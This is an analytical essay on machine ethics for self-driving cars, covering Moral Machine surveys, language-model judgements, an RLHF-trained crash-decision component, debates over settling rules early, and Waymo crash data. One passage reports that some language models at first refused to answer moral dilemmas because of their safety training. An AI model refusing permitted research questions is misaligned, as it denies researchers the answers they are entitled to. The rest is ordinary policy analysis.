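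In *Morality on the road* (2025), several members of the same group tested the model by surveying people with advanced training in philosophy about written scenes. All three elements affected how acceptable participants found the driving. Whether a participant leaned towards utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics made little difference. This suggests that people can agree about much of everyday driving without first agreeing on a moral theory.

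The result is encouraging, but judging whether a driver behaved well at a red light is easier than deciding how to divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver when neither has done anything wrong, as in the overtaking example. Krügel's German survey, in which people accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of others, is closer to that harder problem. It is also unclear what corresponds to a driver's character when software is driving. The nearest equivalent may be the designers' reasons, such as whether they chose a passing distance to protect cyclists or to save time.

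### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In an early study from 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto found that several models' answers broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives, but often followed those preferences more rigidly. The results matter for driving mainly if carmakers use such models to plan a vehicle's movements, as some research systems do.

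*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models of many sizes, most of which answered 10,000 dilemmas. It calculates each model's nine effects, m₁ to m₉, and measures how far they are from the human ones, h₁ to h₉:

distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Larger models tended to come closer to the human answers, but a smaller distance is not a sign of better ethics. A model that ignored age, as EU law requires of a car in choices between lives, would have a distance of at least 0.49 for that reason alone. A model could reduce its distance by learning to favour executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues also published their results and data years before these models existed, so a model's answers may partly reproduce its training data.

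Language models' answers to these dilemmas depend on how a researcher sets up the question. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that models changed their decisions substantially when told to answer as a person of a particular background. Their answers varied more between backgrounds than people's answers do, since respondents' backgrounds made little difference in the original experiment. The models seem to exaggerate differences between social groups, which makes them a poor substitute for asking members of those groups.

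*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models can simulate human behaviour, uses the dilemmas for a more modest purpose. It has a model act as a user of the Moral Machine website and predict which of two outcomes visitors from a given country chose. In one example, staying on course kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, and swerving kills a woman and two elderly people in the car. What visitors chose is a matter of fact, and a model that predicts it well could help forecast public opinion without anyone treating the model as a moral authority.

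*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that some models often refused to answer at first because of their built-in safety training, and that this training may also have influenced the answers they eventually gave. A chatbot can reasonably refuse to answer, but a car about to crash has no equivalent option.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a component for a car directly on people's moral judgements. In their August 2026 design, the component takes over from the ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

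The study used 200 dilemmas, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each dilemma is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are on each path. A codebook specifies the correct action under two theories. The utilitarian answer is the path that injures the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer is always to stay on course.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies also use for chatbots. People compare pairs of actions and pick the more ethical one. A reward model then learns to give each action a score r that predicts their choices:

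probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the standard setting, 70% of the component's training reward comes from these scores and 30% from built-in safety rules. For comparison, Mbrice and colleagues also trained a version with only the reward from the safety rules.

The Kantian version reliably learned to stay on course. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a program that ignored its inputs could also stay on course. The rule is a crude reading of Kant, because it keeps the car on course even when a swerve would hit nobody. Their design includes a penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, which is a better reading of Kant, but it was switched off by default.

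Under the utilitarian rule, the version trained with human feedback gave the codebook's answer in only 42.5% of the test dilemmas, or 17 out of 40. Without the feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The difference is large, though the two figures may not be directly comparable, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. The version with feedback never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of all the dilemmas and always doing so would have scored 50% over the full set.

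Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the component learned this preference faithfully, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. The component still swerved right but never left. Neither a dislike of swerving nor admiration for self-sacrifice would explain that difference, so a fault in training seems at least as likely. In one caption, they themselves blame a reward model that had fitted noise in the preferences. The codebook's utilitarian answer also counts only pedestrians, so killing the passengers to save a pedestrian would count as correct, and it is hard to see why a preference for self-sacrifice would lower the score.

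The feedback came from two people, recruited from a college population because they had never studied ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding may not hold for anyone else, so it can't support their broader suggestion that the method learns ethics as people practise it.

Even with thousands of raters, the accuracy figures would measure agreement with the codebook, and someone would still have to show that the codebook is right. A low score might mean that the raters reject the rule, that the training failed, or that the inputs omit something the raters care about, such as whether a pedestrian was already in danger. A high score shows that a network can detect and follow a pattern, but a network could just as easily learn to steer towards the older of two pedestrians if its inputs included their ages.

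## Whether the framework should be settled early

Several writers want an ethical framework settled early because companies are expanding their fleets while governments could still be waiting for more agreement about how to trade off harms before they write rules. These writers don't always say what the framework should come before.

It is too late to settle an ethical framework before design begins, at least for Waymo, which started in 2009 as a Google project. A framework settled before public testing would have covered people who shared the road with unfinished software, such as Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in 2018. It is also too late to settle one before public testing in the cities where the large fleets drive.

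UN officials aimed to finish global rules for automated vehicles before mass deployment. In 2024 François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on these vehicles, said regulations for electric cars had likewise been ready before the cars reached the market. The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* also reports that the working party's chair planned to have the global rules by mid-2026, and the UN forum adopted them that June. Mass deployment is still some way off. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year.

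The remaining deadline is the first death in which people dispute the car's choice of whom to endanger. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by August 2026 and reported that the cars were not considered at fault. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. One of these was probably the San Francisco crash Shaban reported, in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. In the third, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the side of a Waymo, which matches the Dallas crash in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

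### The argument and who makes it

A column in the Portland Press Herald comes closest to a direct case for early settlement. It welcomed the slow arrival of self-driving cars partly because this left time to form "some social consensus" on their built-in ethics. A fuller argument combines that thought with claims that other writers make separately:

1. Designers fix a vehicle's choices in advance, as Nyholm and Smids argue.
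2. A whole fleet repeats each choice. Himmelreich makes this point about speed at pedestrian crossings. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, make it about faults, which expose every vehicle with the same software.
3. Makers left alone will choose differently from one another, which ISO warns would confuse other road users, or will favour their passengers, as many buyers in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys wanted.
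4. Practices become hard to change once a technology is widespread. Mladenović and colleagues apply this idea to self-driving vehicles.
5. Enough is known to choose. Reed and colleagues think their public research has already found some "ethical red lines" that could serve as a starting point.

The argument that governments should settle the framework before mass deployment depends on the claim that practices become hard to change. If they stayed easy to change, a government could correct any mistake later.

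### Systems that learn their driving

A trained network contains no explicit rule about cyclists, so there may seem to be nothing to settle in advance. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, writes that these cars "are not born smart". Their algorithms are learning as the technology emerges, and society is learning about it at the same time.

This is a good objection to a framework that dictates the weights in a cost function, but a much weaker one to a framework that limits behaviour. A government can require every car to leave cyclists 2 metres of space, and an examiner can measure the gap on a test track without knowing what kind of software produced it.

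Reed and colleagues think learned systems make explicit values more necessary, because a black-box system can't derive ethical values by itself. They propose "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of how society wants the vehicles to behave, with input from the communities where the vehicles will drive. A network trained on human drivers learns some trade-offs, but nobody has chosen them. Writing down a goal doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will follow it, since most of Li and Okhrin's designs didn't consistently stay within their risk limit.

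### Software updates and reversibility

An engineer might answer that a company can change its cars' behavior overnight. Tesla used a recall to remove rolling stops from a whole fleet at once, whereas changing the habits of as many human drivers would have taken years.

Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, which continued after a software update, shows the limits of this reply. In one case, on 12 January 2026, a remote worker also made a mistake. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No" to a prompt about the situation, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Changing the car's rule about school buses would not have corrected the worker's answer.

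The effects of an update are also hard to measure. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate the fleet's overall safety, but it can't show whether one release gave cyclists less room than the one before. So a company may have no evidence that it should reverse a choice, even if doing so would be easy.

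Hardware and established expectations are harder to change than software. A company that has bought 20,000 cars with a particular set of sensors is unlikely to replace them if a regulator later wants better detection of children. Courts and insurers will also develop expectations about what a car should reasonably do, and a maker may worry that changing its policy after a death would look like an admission of fault.

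### What competition could reveal

One advantage of letting manufacturers choose different rules is that we could compare the results and keep the best rule. Settling on a single rule early would prevent that comparison.

Competition works well for large differences in safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and a difference that large can be detected without years of market data.

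Differences in how fleets distribute risk are likely to be much smaller. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured a cyclist over its 271.3 million driverless miles. Suppose a rival fleet drove the same distance and had 18 such crashes. If the two fleets were equally dangerous to cyclists, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. So even if a rival injured cyclists twice as often, 271 million miles of driving by each fleet might not be enough to prove it.

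At present nobody can make the comparison, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS, a US research institute that insurers fund, Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies don't (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Companies also describe their operations differently. In the federal crash reports, Waymo recorded the operator of a driverless car as "none" and Cruise recorded a remote operator. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that counting only "none" as driverless would select 455 Waymo incidents from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

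The worry that makers will favour passengers is equally hard to check, because low crash rates don't show whom a car would protect if it had to choose. Waymo reports a larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes overall. That is only weak evidence against selfish driving, since in Geisslinger's simulations even a purely selfish planner did much less harm to other people than one that ignored risk.

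### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a problem that affects every premise about timing. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, a state called lock-in. Mladenović and colleagues call self-driving vehicles a classic case of this double bind.

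Reed and colleagues use the history of the ordinary car as a warning. Planners in Coventry, a centre of the British car industry, put a three-lane road beside a church founded in 1344. Many decisions about roads, housing and subsidies made cars convenient, but together also brought pollution, congestion and dependence on driving. Reed and colleagues think some of this damage might have been smaller if the affected communities had understood the consequences and had more influence at the time.

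The history of autonomous vehicles also supports the other half of the dilemma, that early decisions are made in ignorance. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide about 80% of its rides by 2022 and private car ownership to end in major US cities by 2025. Neither happened. Philosophers were then debating which ethical setting an owner should choose, but the first large driverless fleets were robotaxis, which often have nobody aboard and whose settings are chosen by the operator. A detailed framework written in 2016 would probably have discussed the owner's choice at length and omitted remote workers and robotaxis blocking fire engines.

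Norway tried to avoid the dilemma by legislating for company trials first and permanent rules later. This makes sense for technical requirements, but designers must already choose how far from cyclists a trial car passes, so they make moral choices before the permanent rules exist.

Some types of rule seem to become harder to change than others. US regulators introduced their crash-reporting order in 2021 and had amended it three times by June 2025. The third amendment removed the zip code from the reporting form, and the regulators put it back that September. By contrast, the March 2026 amendment left the EU's points on equal treatment unchanged, and the German rules rest on a principle of dignity that even a constitutional amendment can't alter. Such resistance to change is an advantage if the rule is right, but if the rule is wrong, settling it early makes the mistake permanent.

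### Whether enough is known to choose

Reed and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus service in a city. They found broad support for five red lines:

- Putting self-driving vehicles on the road should make travel safer.
- The law should set clear limits on how they operate.
- A vehicle should never take a risk just to be quicker or cheaper.
- Everyone on the road should get the same protection.
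- Operators may share data with police, insurers and others who have a reasonable interest, if they do it openly and within privacy law.

These are useful as a statement of values, but they don't provide decision rules. Every moving vehicle takes some risk to save time, so a planner that followed the third red line literally would never let the vehicle move. Equal protection doesn't determine whether to favor the cyclist or the oncoming driver in the overtaking example. The participants also disagreed on the basic question of whether a vehicle must always obey the rules of the road. People in the workshops strongly suggested that it must, while survey respondents wanted it to break a rule if this would prevent an injury.

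Like Savulescu and colleagues, the Portland Press Herald column suggests using ethical theory to decide which public preferences to accept. Under its proposal, a preference for women over men would probably be rejected, while preferences for larger groups and for very young people would probably be accepted. But different experts would accept different preferences. The German code that the column describes forbids any distinction by age, and some philosophers reject counting lives when saving the larger group would endanger a person who was safe.

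Disagreement about moral theory may never end, but that isn't a reason to delay settling a framework, because waiting helps only if it brings new evidence or agreement. Legislators have never agreed on a theory of punishment, and they still pass criminal laws. Persistent disagreement is a reason to avoid claiming that a framework is the correct moral theory, and to choose one that people can accept for different reasons and challenge later.

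### The cost of delay

Settling the rules first could cost lives if it kept safer vehicles off the road. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, built a model to estimate what waiting for nearly perfect vehicles would cost. A user enters assumptions about how safe the vehicles are at first, how quickly they improve, how fast people adopt them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. The model then estimates yearly road deaths with and without autonomous vehicles. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

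| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction in the US | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the vehicles drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the vehicles are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Introducing them early saves 520,000 more lives than delaying, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Across the 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long term, and in nearly all conditions it also did so in the short term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

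The agreement between these scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share assumptions. In particular, Kalra and Groves reasoned that vehicles improve by driving, so keeping them off the road also keeps them from getting safer. RAND stresses that the model calculates the consequences of a user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the vehicles will spread or improve. Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

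Events have followed neither scenario. Waymo opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, but Americans couldn't buy driverless cars that year, and the fleets are still tiny. But Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, more than the 75% advantage that one of the stricter policies in the study would have required. The study was about deaths, though, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to measure those reliably.

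The model's result applies to early settlement only if writing the framework delays the cars. Writing it doesn't have to delay them, because officials can write rules while engineers are still working, as the UN forum did. If a government refused to allow any driverless cars until the public agreed about trolley cases, the delay could last forever, and the model would be a strong argument against that policy. The model is not an argument against a rule about swerving that takes effect before a company's cars are ready.

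Kalra thought the best time to introduce autonomous vehicles was when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after a single crash could stop the whole industry. Some supporters of settling the framework early could add that a disputed death without agreed rules might cause such a backlash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' driverless programmes.

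But neither of those cars had to choose between victims, so a rule on harm trade-offs would not have prevented either crash. Prompt, honest disclosure might have done more to limit the damage to Cruise.

### Positive risk balance and the crash record

A government could allow deployment without first settling who should bear which risk, by requiring only a positive risk balance. This means that the vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers do. But a fleet can pass that test while making some people worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists over a certain distance, and that a driverless fleet injures 20 car occupants and 45 pedestrians and cyclists over the same distance. The total falls from 100 to 65, but walking and cycling become more dangerous. A stricter test would require a positive balance for each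 group of road users.

The newest peer-reviewed crash rates come from Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises their results by type of road user. Teoh and colleagues, who don't work for Waymo, used a different method to analyse its crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read reports of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles from several companies, picked out those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places. Waymo's website has later figures.

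| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries; 92% fewer pedestrian crashes; 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

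These results are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has a positive risk balance for injuries on the streets where it drives. The company's latest figures also suggest that it passes the stricter test for people outside cars. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer than with human drivers, those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer, and those that injured motorcyclists were 82% rarer. These totals show no sign of a shift of danger towards cyclists, though Hölzer's worry that overall safety might hide one was reasonable.

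The independent study's results for cyclists are less certain. Waymo had only three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, and plausible values ranged from 62% lower to 269% higher. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where it had driven very little.

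The comparison with human drivers is also limited because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a fleet can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Driving conditions also differ. In their study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no data on mileage by speed limit to correct for this.

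Empty cars also make crashes look less severe. Of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, 28% injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. When somebody was aboard the driverless car, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed have also fallen by 82%. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reply is convincing that there is a benefit, but less convincing about its exact size.

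There have still been too few fatal crashes to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a car would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in three by August 2026. If their fatal crash rate were the same as the human rate, they would still have had about a 15% chance of being in three or fewer.

Finally, the results come from one company. Autoware's performance on the test track shows that another level 4 system can be far more dangerous. A government that uses positive risk balance needs each operator's own record, and a new operator has no record before it starts.

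### Which rules came before the cars

We can check the argument for settling the framework early against what happened in places that wrote rules before driverless service began and in those that wrote them afterwards. The dates of Waymo's public launches come from IIHS, and the dates for Texas law come from Legal Examiner's *waymo under federal investigation after child pedestrian crash*.

| Place | Rules | Driverless service |
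|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Voluntary question on ethical conflicts in 2016, dropped a year later; crash reporting from 2021 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 |
| California | Crash reporting for test vehicles from 2014 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2022 |
| Texas | Light oversight from 2017; authorisation law in effect from September 2025 | Waymo in Austin, 2024 |
| Germany | Ethics code, 2017; act, 2021; ordinance, 2022 | Waymo plans to start in Munich in 2027 |
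| EU | Regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022 | Pony AI trial rides in Zagreb, 2026 |
| UN | Adopted June 2026; expected in force January 2027 | After the American launches |

Europe mostly wrote its rules before driverless cars were on the road, while the United States mostly allowed the cars first. Early rules may have kept driverless cars out of Europe, but another possible explanation is that the leading companies are American and Chinese and started in their home markets. The table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

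The American record shows that a fleet can reach a low crash rate without any public framework for harm trade-offs. But a general authorisation law doesn't solve every problem, as the school bus violations in Austin continued after the new Texas law took effect.

Acting early didn't settle the hardest questions in Europe either. The German act took effect years before any large fleet, but neither it nor the EU regulation has an explicit rule on whether a car may endanger one person to save several, and the UN rules don't appear to have one. No public authority appears to have decided how much a passenger's time may count against a cyclist's safety, or how long a stuck robotaxi may block a street that an ambulance might need. The drafters of the early texts mainly settled what they could agree on, such as the ban on weighing age or sex.

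### Fixing outcomes, or procedures and review dates

A government can act early without deciding every outcome permanently. It could set a provisional rule with a review date, or specify only what companies must record and publish. In an invented example, there are two possible rules for passing cyclists, and the better one would prevent ten more injuries a year. Officials have a 60% chance of picking the better rule today and a 90% chance after three years of data. If they leave the matter open, half the cars follow each rule. The table gives the expected number of extra injuries over 20 years.

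| Policy | If practice is easy to change | If an attempt to change it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a rule now, permanently | 80 | 80 |
| Fix a rule now, review it after three years | 29 | 55 |
| Leave it to makers, fix a rule after three years | 32 | 66 |

Reviewing the rule matters much more than starting early. If practice is easy to change, acting now prevents only three more injuries than waiting, while reviewing the rule prevents 51 more than leaving it alone. Hardening strengthens the case for an early provisional rule, but only if makers' habits harden as much as official rules do. If only official rules hardened, waiting would result in 32 injuries and acting early in 55. Arguing for early settlement because of lock-in therefore requires showing that companies are harder to move than regulators, and there is little evidence on this.

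Writers on regulation have defended revisable rules for other reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recommends flexible rules modeled on the NTSB's practice of learning from every crash. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that the system Congress designed for cars decades ago is already agile enough to support safety and innovation. That system has allowed quick recalls, but a recall responds to a defect, and a car that gives cyclists slightly less room than it should may never cause a crash that looks like the result of a defect.

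A government should expect to revise the required passing distance, because better crash data could change what distance is right. There is no reason to set a review date for a ban on weighing people's sex, since no crash data could show that a woman's life is worth more than a man's. It is harder to say whether a rule on swerving to save several people by endangering one should be open to revision. Data could show how reliably a car can carry out the swerve, but people would still disagree about whether it should be allowed to. Until a legislature decides, a rule against steering towards someone who was safe has the practical advantage of doing the least damage when the car has misread the scene.

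Procedures alone would leave two companies free to protect cyclists differently, as IEEE 7000 does, but they would make the difference visible if the data were good enough. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in July 2026 that the present US system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles separated. They also want standard codes for injuries and damage, because they had to read hundreds of written accounts for their results.

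Jang's work shows why written accounts are a poor substitute for such codes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck the other party. A language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified seven of these crashes. Tows can also mislead. Only the autonomous vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed, mainly because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

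Voluntary disclosure can't fill these gaps. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that it contacted the federal regulator on the day its car hit the child in Santa Monica, but Cruise filed a false report about its own crash. A company with something to hide is least likely to volunteer information, so an early requirement to report mileage and crash data would be useful whatever a government later decides about outcomes.

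A review date should also depend on how far the fleets have driven. At Waymo's present rate of cyclist injuries, two fleets would each need to drive about 700 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting that one injured cyclists twice as often as the other. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Waymo added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, another 700 million would take three and a half years. A regulator that wanted an answer sooner could require companies to use different passing distances in different cities, within limits it already considers safe, and measure how closely the cars pass and how often cyclists have to brake or swerve.
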